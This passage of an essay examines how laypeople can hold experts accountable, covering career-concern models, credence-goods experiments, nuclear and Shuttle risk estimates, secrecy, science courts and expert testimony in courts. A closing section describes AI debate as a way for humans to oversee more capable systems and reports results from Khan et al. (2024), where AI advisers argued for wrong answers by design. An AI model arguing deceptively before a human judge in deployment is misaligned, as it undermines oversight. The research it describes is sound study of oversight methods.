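His main example is a fund manager who can buy shares in large, established companies or in small technology firms. The two kinds of shares are equally likely to do better. Half of all managers are good, but managers do not know which kind they are. A bad manager's research is no better than a coin toss. A good manager's research is always right when technology shares will do better, but no better than a coin toss when established companies will.

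If investors see only their returns, a manager does best by following his research, and he makes the right choice five times out of eight. If they also see what he bought, they can tell that a manager who bought established companies in a year when technology shares did better is a bad one, because a good manager would have known. Buying technology shares never exposes a manager in this way, so all managers buy them regardless of their research. They are then right only half the time, and investors can no longer tell good managers from bad ones.

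Prat relates this to earlier evidence that American pension funds earned less on shares than mutual funds did. Pension managers explain their strategies to professional clients, while mutual fund investors mostly see the yearly return. The result fits his model, but the two kinds of fund also differ in other ways.

A manager is less tempted to conform when the forum is likely to see the consequences, because ignoring his research will often lose money. Prat concludes that governments can safely reveal more about decisions when the results are easier to see. With a large public project, the provisions are often visible at once but the effects take years. The Kemmerer permit is an extreme case, because anyone can read the commissioners' decision now but its consequences may take decades to appear.

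This is a partial defence of the secrecy that Snow attacked. But in Prat's model the expert wants only to look competent, so outsiders have no self-dealing to expose. Real agencies may have something to hide, and the fire alarms that McCubbins and Schwartz described need open documents. Delayed publication is a compromise. According to Prat, Sweden lets citizens see the papers behind a public decision only after the government has carried it out, which for a reactor may be too late to prevent construction.

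Fox and Van Weelden showed in *Costly transparency* that seeing the consequences can also do harm when one kind of error is much worse than another. Suppose that a new technology has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous and that a disaster would be ten times as bad as going without it. By the rule for inductive risk, a regulator should withhold it, because 10 per cent is above the limit of 1 in 11. But nine times out of ten, the technology she withheld will turn out to have been safe. If the forum counts how often she is right, she can improve her record by releasing it. To avoid this, the forum has to weigh her errors by how bad they are, a judgement that laypeople are entitled to make.

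### Paying for work that the customer cannot check

A driver whose car runs again after a repair doesn't know whether the car needed the new gearbox the mechanic put in. Economists call such services credence goods, because the customer has to take their quality on trust even after receiving them. Medical treatment and safety reviews are also credence goods. The seller can provide too little, provide too much, or charge for work he didn't do.

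The economists Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter tested four remedies in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), a laboratory experiment with 936 participants. Participants traded for 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four customers. In each round, each customer had a major or a minor problem with equal probability, and only the seller could tell which. A major treatment cost the seller 6 units and solved either problem. A minor treatment cost 2 units and solved only a minor problem. A solved problem was worth 10 units to the customer. Customers could also choose not to trade.

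The researchers ran versions of this market with and without each remedy:

- **Liability** obliged sellers to solve the problem.
- **Verifiability** let customers see which treatment they had received, so that sellers could not charge for the major treatment after supplying the minor one.
- **Reputation** let customers recognise sellers they had dealt with before.
- **Competition** let customers choose among the sellers after seeing their prices.

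In theory, either liability or verifiability should have been enough. Verifiability works through prices. Suppose the minor treatment costs the seller 2 and the major one costs him 6. If he charges 6 and 10, he earns 4 either way and has no reason to cheat. If he charges 6 and 8, he earns 4 from the minor treatment but only 2 from the major one, so a customer who understands his costs should expect him to undertreat. In practice, liability made a large difference and verifiability at best a small one. Reputation had little effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but did not make the market more efficient when sellers were not liable.

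Customers had the least to work out under liability, because they did not have to infer a seller's motives from his price list. That supports the case for incentives over evaluation. But the experiment's rules enforced liability perfectly, because a liable seller could not choose a treatment that was too small. In practice, a court would have to establish that the seller caused the failure, and he would need enough money to pay for it. Customers in the experiment could also tell when their problem remained. Real liability law resembles the experiment's version less as failures become more expensive and take longer to appear.

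### Choosing people who would do it anyway

In *A "Selection Model" of Political Representation* (2009), the political theorist Jane Mansbridge questioned the assumption that control has to come from rewards and penalties. A principal who relies on sanctions watches the agent and uses rewards or penalties to give her a reason to behave well. The alternative is to select an agent who already wants the same things as the principal, then mostly leave her alone while keeping the power to remove her.

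Selecting experts who already want to make the right decision removes much of the need to monitor them. It also avoids treating conscientious people as if they cared only about their jobs, since that treatment can make them less conscientious. In the pandering example, an expert who values the right decision more than her office makes that decision whatever the value of q, so a forum that can find such people doesn't have to wait for results. Strong sanctions can make them harder to find, because when every official does the popular thing to keep her job, voters can't tell which of them would have done better without the threat of losing it.

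Mansbridge's approach works only if there are enough suitable candidates and a way to recognise them. Magazinnik's notes describe a model by Sean Gailmard and John Patty that suggests why these candidates may have strong opinions. Government usually pays less than private employers, so "slackers", who care mostly about their salary, have little reason to invest in expertise there. "Zealots", who care about policy, will invest in it if they get enough discretion to use what they learn. A government can therefore have unskilled clerks or skilled people with agendas, but it cannot expect its skilled people to be neutral.

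An engineer may accept a lower salary to work at the NRC because she worries about accidents or because she wants the country to build more reactors. A senator who can't assess a sodium pump can still ask about her motives and compare her answers with her past speeches and employers. But an engineer who shares the senator's aims may be wrong about the pump, and to judge her skill, the senator has to rely on the kinds of evidence Goldman described.

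### What the models assume about results

In Maskin and Tirole's model, voters either learn for certain whether a decision was right or learn nothing. Real outcomes are less clear evidence, because good decisions can turn out badly and bad ones well. In the pump example, a careful installation fails 5 per cent of the time and a careless one 30 per cent. A failure therefore multiplies the odds of carelessness by 6, while a year without a failure multiplies them by about 0.74 (70/95). An owner who initially thought carelessness as likely as care would still put its probability at about 42 per cent after a year without a failure. She could judge the contractor reliably from many pumps, but a single pump gives her very little evidence unless it breaks.

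The models also assume that the forum can find out whether the choice was right, whichever way it went. If the NRC had refused the Kemmerer permit, nobody would have seen whether the plant was safe, so a commissioner who wrongly refused it would have had little fear of being found out. One who wrongly granted it might be exposed, but only if the plant failed while she was still in office or cared about her reputation. The forum must also know whom to blame, which is hard when engineers, staff and commissioners have all contributed.

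Some institutions can make results visible sooner. Maskin and Tirole suggest independent evaluation boards, such as the office that audits federal programmes for Congress, to raise q, and outside auditors of AI developers have a similar purpose. Maskin and Tirole think such evaluators should not have to seek re-election, because they might then pander too. But an evaluator's report is still an expert's opinion, not a result that laypeople can see for themselves. Incentives avoid premise 2 most convincingly where failures are frequent, visible and traceable, as with leaking pipes and broken pumps, but catastrophes are so rare that q may be close to zero.

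## Why rare disasters and secrecy weaken accountability

According to premise 4 of the evaluation argument, laypeople cannot wait and judge decisions about dangerous technology by their results. Incentives also depend on those results. A forum may lack the results it needs because disasters can be so rare that years without one prove very little, and because the people in charge may hide the smaller failures that could have served as evidence instead.

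### How much an accident-free record proves

Suppose a reactor has the same small probability p of a serious accident every year. The chance of getting through n reactor-years (one reactor running for one year, n times over) without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Statisticians usually rule out a value of p if it would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The borderline value satisfies:

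e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

At 95 per cent confidence, a record of n reactor-years without an accident rules out only accident rates above about 3/n per reactor-year. A hundred accident-free reactor-years rule out only rates above about 3 per cent a year. To rule out rates above 1 in 20,000 a year, a country would need about 60,000 accident-free reactor-years. With 100 reactors that would take 600 years, and the original designs would no longer be in use by then.

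Shorter records barely distinguish a safe industry from a dangerous one. If the true rate is one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of 200 reactor-years without an accident is 99 per cent. If the reactors are ten times as dangerous, the chance is still 90 per cent. The clean record therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the safer rate by only 1.1.

### The Rasmussen report and its reviewers

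By 1975 the standard American reactors had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting their fuel. That record ruled out only meltdown rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year, so engineers who wanted a better figure had to calculate it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) did this. It is also known as WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report, after its director, the MIT nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen. Sixty people worked on it over three years. They drew event trees, which start from a failure such as a burst pipe and trace what follows if each safety system works or fails. They then used fault trees, with data on pumps, valves and human error, to estimate how often each system would fail.

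The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt, the accident that can release large amounts of radioactivity, at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. With 100 reactors, that meant about one every 200 years. Its executive summary, written for the public, said an accident at one of those 100 reactors was about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor was. This comparison counted deaths soon after the accident but not later cancers, which the study estimated separately. It said "a broader segment of society" should decide whether the risk was acceptable.

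Congressman Morris Udall, a lawyer who chaired the House committee responsible for nuclear energy, wrote to the NRC about his misgivings, particularly over the summary. In response, the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, including past critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound. They could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but were sure that Rasmussen's team, which had claimed to be right to within a factor of five, had "greatly understated" the uncertainty.

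In one example, the team estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods would fail together. Control rods stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core. If each rod failed independently once in 10,000 times, the chance was 1 in a trillion. If one failure in every 100 disabled all the rods, it was 1 in a million. The team took the geometric mean, √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶), which is 1 in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about 1 in 2 million, a risk 500 times higher. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind".

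Anyone who remembers school mathematics can follow that criticism, but only after somebody has found the calculation. Lewis and his colleagues complained that specialists could hardly follow the study's reasoning, and a public document that nobody can follow protects its authors from criticism almost as much as secrecy would.

The main conclusion was easier to explain. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an edition of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Robert MacNeil asked Lewis whether the findings could be right even though no one could measure whether they were. Lewis said yes, and that he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, defended the core-melt estimate as probably 12 times too pessimistic. But it also said the error bars were 13 times too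 narrow. A layperson could give this agreement about the uncertainty a lot of weight, because the industry had a strong reason to prefer a confident number.

In January 1979 Joseph Hendrie, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), sent Congress a new policy statement. In it, the commissioners withdrew their endorsement of the executive summary and said they no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). They still supported using the method to compare one design or accident with another, provided there were enough data. Probabilistic risk assessment now has a major role in American reactor regulation, according to an NRC leaflet.

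### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the core melted. *Three Mile Island*, a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, cites several studies that found the radiation had a negligible effect on people's physical health.

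The accident was stronger evidence than all the quiet years before it. Assuming a round figure of 500 reactor-years of American experience up to then, a true rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year would have meant only a 2.5 per cent chance of a core melt. At 1 in 4,000, the top of Rasmussen's error range, the chance would have been 12 per cent, and at 1 in 500 it would have been 63 per cent. A single partial melt is not enough to establish which rate was right, but it makes the original estimate look too optimistic.

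Rasmussen's team had been more successful at predicting the kind of accident, and had identified small losses of coolant and human error as important sources of risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and his colleagues criticised the NRC for not adequately reflecting this finding in its research and regulation.

President Carter appointed a commission to investigate the Three Mile Island accident, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Its 12 members came from "all walks of life", according to Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*. They included a nuclear engineer and a physicist, but also a state governor, the head of the steelworkers' union and a resident of nearby Middletown. The commission concluded that the fundamental problems were with people, not equipment, and that preventing a similar accident would require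 changes in organisation, procedures and, above all, attitudes.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given priority to safety. Officials could label a fault that affected many plants "generic" and then license each plant without fixing it. Applicants had to analyse accidents that began with a single failure, but not accidents that involved two independent failures at once. The company that ran the plant had never applied its quality checks to the relief valve, because the valve did not count as "safety-related". Kemeny recalled in MIT Technology Review that a manufacturer's head of training had proudly said his most important improvement was to ban engineers from teaching operators, because nobody could understand the engineers.

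The commissioners made the line between people and equipment sound sharper than it is, since a control room that misleads its operators is also badly designed equipment. But the distinction matters for lay oversight, because a steelworker who cannot calculate how fast a core heats up can still ask who teaches the operators and what happens when somebody reports a fault.

### The Space Shuttle

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-ring seals in one of its solid-fuel booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the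 higher estimates and managers the lower ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The estimates for the main engines alone differed almost as much. NASA's managers put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, and the engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought it was 1 or 2 in 100.

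The Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last flight. If the risk of losing a Shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of such a record was 79 per cent, and if it was 1 in 100,000, the record was almost certain, so the flights could not show which figure was right. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had flown 135 missions and lost two Shuttles, Challenger and Columbia. The chance of losing at least two is about 39 per cent at a risk of 1 in 100, but about one in a million at 1 in 100,000. The record now showed that the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 was badly wrong, but by then the programme had run for 30 years and 14 people had died.

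The shuttle's successful flights after the Challenger disaster also gave little information about its failure rate. NASA completed 87 missions between Challenger and the loss of Columbia in 2003. By the 3/n rule, those successes ruled out only failure rates above 1 in 29.

### What an outsider could have noticed

A senator could ask where the figure of 1 in 100,000 came from without understanding rocket engines. The official responsible for range safety had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". They were saying what the probability ought to be, without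 giving evidence that it was that high.

An outsider could also have noticed officials changing the definition of failure. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all. When gas eroded one to a third of its radius, officials claimed a safety factor of three because a ring in a test had failed only when cut three times as deep. Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked.

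He found similar reasoning about the turbine blades in the main engines. American aviation regulators counted a cracked blade as a failure, but NASA came to accept cracks as a maintenance problem and to count only a completely broken blade as a failure. A layperson who compared the old rule with the new one could have asked what engineers had learned about cracks that justified the change.

These warning signs also produce false alarms. The main engines never destroyed a Shuttle, although engineers improved them over the years, and most organisations that handle complicated machines have records of odd events that didn't lead to an accident. A sudden change in the rules gives a forum good reason to demand an explanation, but doesn't prove an accident is coming. The outsider would also have needed access to the internal reviews in which managers accepted the damaged seals, and Feynman saw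 those because Challenger had already exploded.

The GAO's review of Three Mile Island found that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time, and that earlier GAO reports had identified many of the same problems. The auditors had access and could question and judge the regulator, but they could not impose changes.

### Which limits come from nuclear weapons themselves

Secrecy about nuclear weapons makes the shortage of results worse. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), Sterre van Buuren, a researcher at Sciences Po in Paris, distinguished between limits on democratic control that result from the weapons themselves and limits that result from choices about how to use them. She considered control both before a decision, when citizens might agree to a policy, and after it, when they might hold leaders to account.

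| Limit on control | Where it comes from | What would loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| One leader can order a launch | A strategy of retaliating within minutes | Slower retaliation, or a shared decision on any first strike |
| Voters can't tell which candidates would use the weapons | The belief that deterrence needs a convincing threat | Trusting the weapons' existence to deter |
| Citizens can't learn about costs, accidents and past decisions | Secrecy far beyond weapon designs | Narrow, stated grounds for secrecy |
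| Nobody can stop a war once it starts | The weapons' speed and the few people needed to fire them | Only disarmament |
| No electorate or court may survive to judge the leader | The weapons' destructiveness | Only disarmament |
| Most of the people at risk have no vote | The weapons' global reach | Only disarmament |

Governments justify giving one person the power to launch nuclear weapons on the grounds that a missile would hit within minutes of being detected. Van Buuren replied that this deadline applies only to retaliation. In 1985 the United States estimated that if the Soviet Union attacked Europe, it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first, which is long enough to consult selected legislators or judges. Retaliation can also wait if the weapons are on submarines that would survive an attack, and India plans to retaliate after a delay. But an attack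 might kill everyone with the authority to give the order, so a government that waits may have to delegate the decision to unelected officers.

Prior agreement is also difficult when a policy depends on deception. Most voters might want nuclear weapons to deter an enemy but never want anyone to fire them. A government that openly adopted this policy would weaken its own threat. A candidate who would never fire the weapons must therefore sound like one who would, so voters cannot choose between the two. Van Buuren thinks a country could avoid this deception if it assumed that the existence of its weapons alone was frightening enough to deter an enemy, though she admits that the public might find this hard to believe.

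Van Buuren's analysis shows that governments have alternatives, but these may be less safe. Nobody can measure how well each strategy deters, because decades without a nuclear war are compatible with most of them, and perhaps with luck. She acknowledges that this uncertainty encourages governments to choose the most secretive and centralised arrangement in case they need it. But if officials say that nuclear weapons make democratic control impossible, she can still reasonably reply that they should have to name the threat each restriction guards against.

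The limits in the last three rows are much harder to answer. In a conventional war, citizens can refuse to enlist or stop making shells. A nuclear war needs very few people and may end before anyone else can object. Premise 4 is therefore nearly true of a launch order against another nuclear power. It is less true of decisions about the arsenal's design, cost and safety, which officials make over years.

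### Near misses as substitute results

Disasters are too rare to test a risk estimate, but a forum can count the smaller failures that lead to them. Suppose a core melts only if a valve sticks open, the operators misread the leak and a backup then fails. If experts estimate that a valve sticks once in 10 reactor-years, operators misread one leak in 50 and the backup fails one time in 40, they should expect one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years (10 × 50 × 40). A core melt may be centuries away, but 500 reactor-years should produce about 50 stuck valves and one misread leak. If operators have misread ten of the 50 leaks, something is wrong with the estimate, and a legislator can see that from the count.

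The last step remains uncertain, because 500 reactor-years would test the backup only about once. The multiplication is also valid only if the backup still fails one time in 40 after operators have misread a leak. If the same poor training causes them to switch off the backup, it might fail one time in four, and the true rate would be 1 in 2,000. Near misses are therefore more useful for warning of danger than for measuring how likely an accident is.

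Warnings also have to reach somebody who will act on them. In September 1977, the same type of valve that later failed at Three Mile Island stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

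People can draw opposite conclusions from a near miss. NASA's managers treated each flight that survived seal erosion as evidence that erosion was tolerable, while Feynman compared this to taking comfort from the first shot in Russian roulette. A lay forum can usefully ask whether the designers expected the equipment to behave that way. If they did not, a safe return is a poor reason to fly again until somebody can explain what happened. A forum that punishes people for every fault they report will soon stop receiving reports, so it should penalize only people who conceal or ignore a fault.

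### Whom a secret protects

Laypeople cannot judge experts by near misses instead of results if officials hide the near misses. False alarms have almost started a nuclear war several times. Van Buuren reports that the American authorities denied nuclear weapons accidents and distorted their history to appear infallible. In *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, van Buuren adds that secrecy made it easier for France to expose thousands of civilians to radiation during its tests in Polynesia.

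Some of these secrets protect the public. An enemy who knew where a country's submarines were could destroy them, and a published weapon design could help another government build a bomb. But the people of Polynesia gained nothing from not knowing their own radiation doses. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes a report on major reactor accidents that the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, did not release until after somebody leaked it to the group in 1973. The group campaigns on reactor safety, so it has an interest in telling this story, but it is hard to see how releasing the report would have helped an enemy.

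One way to tell the two kinds apart is to ask who could use the information. Officials have a case for secrecy if an attacker could use the information to cause harm, but if only voters, courts or journalists could use it, the secret mainly protects the person who made the decision. Van Buuren points out that the executive usually decides what to classify, so the official whom disclosure would embarrass often applies the test. Someone else therefore needs the power to overrule that official.

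Legislators and inspectors with security clearance could help hold experts accountable, because they can read secret files without publishing them. They could also judge results sooner, because they could see near misses as they happened. But they can ask only for files they know exist, and a legislator who finds something alarming cannot tell voters why she is alarmed. In the missile defence dispute, senators heard conflicting accounts of what a secret committee had concluded, and the public could not read its report to check. Clearance also gives an inspector no influence over a programme unless she can delay it, cut its budget or force an answer, which the GAO's auditors could not do before Three Mile Island.

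Disclosing secret decisions after a delay would let the public judge them. Van Buuren reports that American nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to be declassified, so an official who made a decision at 50 would be 107 when the public could read about it. A delay of five or ten years would expose more officials' decisions while they still had careers or reputations to lose. This would not work for every secret. If a government revealed that a past leader had been bluffing about nuclear war, enemies might doubt the next leader's threats.

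Secrecy sometimes protects both the public and the officials at fault. In 1982, Dahl found an American warning centre without reliable emergency power. Publishing the fault at once could have helped an attacker choose when to strike, but keeping it from everyone would have shielded the people who had neglected it. An inspector with security clearance could have ordered a generator, checked that it worked, and then released the file.

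## Opposing experts before a lay judge

Someone who could never find the flaw in a technical argument may still recognise it once a rival expert points it out. This counts against premise 3 of the evaluation argument, that laypeople can ask good questions but cannot evaluate technical answers. Suppose an expert claims that 8,633 is prime. A layperson checking this by hand might have to try two dozen divisors. If a rival replies that 89 × 97 = 8,633, the layperson can confirm the error with one multiplication.

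This is the argument for having experts attack each other's reasons in front of a lay judge. She has to do more than in second-order assessment, because she must weigh the experts' reasons as well as the experts themselves.

Few technical disputes end in a multiplication, and a rival who is paid to object will object to sound arguments too. The judge therefore learns nothing from the mere fact that he objects. She learns something only if real flaws convince her more often than invented ones:

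new odds of a flaw = old odds × P(objection convinces her, if the flaw is real) / P(objection convinces her, if it is invented)

Suppose one safety analysis in five has a serious flaw, so the odds of a flaw are 1 to 4. If real flaws convince the judge 80 per cent of the time and invented ones 20 per cent, a convincing objection raises the odds to 1 to 1, a probability of 50 per cent. If a skilled speaker can make invented flaws convince her 80 per cent of the time as well, the odds stay at 1 to 4 whether or not she is convinced.

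### Kantrowitz's science court

In 1967 Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist, proposed an institution that journalists later named the science court. He was concerned about decisions that involve moral and political choices and must be made before scientists agree on the facts. Governments usually took such questions to advisory committees, but he thought committee members often arrived with fixed opinions and lacked public accountability. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) reports that Kantrowitz wanted to separate the factual questions from the moral and political ones, separate the judges from the advocates, and publish the results. In 1975 he added cross-examination, so that each side could expose weaknesses in the other's case.

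President Ford's administration set up a task force under Kantrowitz, which published a detailed plan in 1976. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields, because anyone from the field in dispute would probably have taken a side already. They would list the claims both sides accepted, give findings on the disputed ones, and say which questions they could not answer. *Science Court Experiment* explains that they would not recommend any policy. By January 1977, 28 leading scientific organisations had endorsed a trial of the idea. Jimmy Carter became president that month, his administration had other priorities, and the federal trial never took place.

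Jurs also collects the critics' objections. The physicist Barry Casper argued that choosing which factual questions matter already involves values. Richard Talbott pointed out that anyone competent to judge a technical dispute has probably formed firm views about it. The legal scholar Abraham Sofaer thought adversarial hearings, though good at treating people fairly, were badly suited to finding the truth. Other critics compared the court to the trial of Galileo. The court's reports would have had no legal force, but scientists on the losing side might still have found it harder to get funding.

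Kantrowitz's judges would have been laypeople only in the sense that they lacked specialist training in the disputed field. A chemist judging a dispute about radiation still knows what a control group is and can read a graph. Even if his court had worked, it would have shown little about whether people without scientific training could judge such disputes.

### A power line in Minnesota

The best-known attempt to hold a science court concerned a 400-kilovolt power line that two electricity cooperatives wanted to build across western Minnesota. Its towers would be about 180 feet high, and the line would cut diagonally across some fields. According to MNopedia's *Power Line Controversy*, farmers objected that the towers would spoil their land and obstruct irrigation, that the wires would make aerial spraying dangerous, and that the planners had exaggerated the need for electricity. Some also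 feared that the line would harm people and livestock. A state council held hearings, rejected the health claims and approved the route.

In early 1977 the new governor, Rudy Perpich, suggested a science court. A mediator could not get the utilities and the protesters to agree on procedures, and by spring 1978 the idea had been abandoned. Perpich had meanwhile made 175 state troopers available to control the protests. Vandals later toppled 16 towers, but the power line opened in August 1979.

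Most of the farmers' complaints would have been outside the court's scope. Scientists could have examined whether the line would produce dangerous levels of ozone, but not whether a family should have to accept a tower on land it had farmed for decades. Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, concluded from the case that a science court could help with narrow regulatory questions on which scientists disagree, but is not an effective way to resolve a conflict once the public has joined in.

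Casper and the political scientist Paul Wellstone wrote an influential account of the failure, but neither was neutral. They had coached the protesters, according to History News Network's *Powerline Politics in the 1970s and Today*, and Casper and a farmer, Alice Tripp, ran against Perpich in the 1978 Democratic primary, winning 20 per cent of the vote (Tripp 1980, *Farmers Topple Towers*). Kantrowitz, who was no more neutral, replied that Minnesota had never tried his procedure. He claimed success in two other cases, including one in which the threat of a science court brought experts together to discuss routine breast X-rays for women under 50, and professional societies then changed their advice.

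### Two lists instead of a verdict

The sociologist Allan Mazur, who served on the task force, later helped run small trials at universities. In Mazur (1993), *The Science Court*, he describes refereeing the first stages of a trial on whether electromagnetic fields from power lines harm health. The leading scientists on each side had testified at the same New York hearings for three years without ever discussing their disagreements with each other. Mazur asked the two who warned of a hazard, Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, to list their factual claims, and sent the list to their opponents. The opponents replied that the claims were vague and untestable. Becker and Marino rewrote them, and the opponents generally thought the new version was much better.

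Mazur reports that in these trials the experts always disagreed about less than anyone had expected. Nobody could settle the few disputes that remained, usually for lack of data. Mazur had helped to design the science court and so had no obvious reason to want its judges removed, but he concluded that it did not need them. A referee could instead help the two sides produce one list of claims they accepted and another of claims they disputed.

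Mazur's result matters for premise 3 because a layperson can use such lists without evaluating the reasons behind them. In the missile defence dispute of 1969, a senator would have learned from them that the two estimates of surviving missiles depended largely on whether the Soviet Union could retarget its missiles within seconds. She would then have had to decide how to vote without knowing whether it could, which is a political decision. But Mazur's participants worked in something like a college seminar, where they risked little by admitting a weak point. He also stopped the power-line trial before any hearing took place.

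He also noticed that the side losing the political fight always wanted a science court, while the winning side had to be pushed into it. Minnesota fits this pattern. The state's supreme court ruled for the utilities in September 1977, and in December the protesters were calling for a science court in their newsletter. If participation is voluntary, a company that already has its permit will therefore be hard to recruit.

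### Citizens as judges

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk revived the idea of a science court, with ordinary citizens as judges, in her book *Politics and Expertise* (2021). In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), she describes a court where scientists would defend two sides of a policy question, such as whether to impose a strict Covid-19 lockdown or a looser one. They would question each other to bring out the evidence and the uncertainty in each position. A randomly selected jury would then choose between the policies.

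Kantrowitz wanted his judges to deal only with facts, but Pamuk's jurors bring their political beliefs with them. Pamuk argued on the Page 99 Test (2022), a website where authors discuss their books, that a court should take up the facts and values in a policy question together. This answers Casper's objection, since nobody has to pretend that the choice of questions is neutral. The court also doesn't have to find scientists who know the subject well but have no opinion about it.

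It also makes the verdict harder to interpret. If nine of twelve jurors prefer the looser lockdown, they may have found the scientists who argued for it more convincing, or they may care more about keeping schools open. Mazur would have separated the factual question from the policy question. He insisted that in practice people could easily discuss whether chemicals leaking from the Love Canal waste dump had made residents ill without discussing what the government should do about it. He seems right that the questions can be separated, although scientists may still disagree about how much evidence is enough to answer yes to the factual one. A jury could report separately on what it believes and what it recommends, which would preserve most of the benefit of Pamuk's proposal.

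Whoever chooses the two policies could also leave out a better third one. The jury's verdict would be non-binding advice, according to Oxford Political Review's *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* (2024). Like Dahl's minipopulus, the jury would therefore depend on others to impose consequences. Pamuk also wants scientific advisory committees to publish minority opinions, so that a politician can see that experts disagree before anyone convenes a jury.

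### What courts ask of judges and jurors

American courts already put opposing experts before laypeople. For most of the twentieth century, many followed the Frye rule, under which a judge admitted scientific testimony only if the relevant scientists generally accepted the method behind it, so the judge didn't have to assess the method personally.

The Supreme Court changed this for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects. Trial judges must now decide whether an expert's testimony fits the facts of the case and whether the expert's method is reliable. They can consider whether anyone can test the method, how often it gives wrong results, whether it has passed peer review and whether other scientists accept it. Appeal courts rarely overturn these decisions. R Street Institute's *Alarm Bells for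 MDLS* complains that trial judges make them with little outside help. Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected at the time that the ruling would require judges to become amateur scientists.

A survey of 400 state judges, published in 2001 by Sophia Gatowski and her colleagues, supports his point. Most of the judges understood peer review and general acceptance, but only about one in 20 could clearly explain what it means for a theory to be testable or how to use an error rate. So they could use the evidence of reputation that Goldman recommends but struggled to evaluate methods, as premise 3 predicts.

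The Supreme Court expected cross-examination and opposing witnesses to expose weak testimony that a judge lets through. The psychologists Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera tested this in 2008 with mock jurors who read a trial transcript, varying the quality of the defence expert's research and whether an opposing expert criticised it. The opposing expert made the jurors more sceptical of the defence expert but did not help them tell good research from bad. In an earlier experiment, Joel Cooper and his colleagues found that an expert's credentials influenced mock jurors when the testimony was complicated, but not when it was simple. Jurors who read a transcript alone have less chance to correct one another than jurors in a real trial. Even so, Levett and Kovera's result is the most direct evidence here against the idea that people recognise a flaw once somebody has pointed it out.

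The way lawyers choose experts makes the jurors' task harder. In CancerNetwork's *Judges Urged to Appoint Their Own Expert Witnesses*, Bernard Goldstein, who directed an environmental health institute, observed that scientific opinion usually forms a bell curve and that each side's lawyers pick a witness from one end of it. A jury therefore hears one expert on each side whether the field is evenly divided or 95 per cent of it agrees. Goldstein wanted judges to appoint neutral experts. Jurs goes further and proposes a federal court with scientifically expert judges for the hardest cases. Either change would probably improve the verdicts, but laypeople would still have to trust the neutral experts or the expert judges.

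### Debates between AI systems

AI researchers have studied the same question because they expect to supervise systems that know more than they do. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. If one system supports its answer with several claims, the other challenges the claim it considers weakest. The first defends that claim with narrower ones, and the process continues until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check.

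In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested a simpler version with language models that newer systems have since far surpassed. Judges answered questions about science fiction stories they were not allowed to read, choosing between the correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of a model that had the full story each argued for a different answer. They wrote simultaneously for three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. They could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text so that the judges knew which were genuine.

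| What the judge received | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
| One AI adviser, assigned the wrong answer half the time | 78% | 54% |
| A debate between two AI systems | 88% | 76% |

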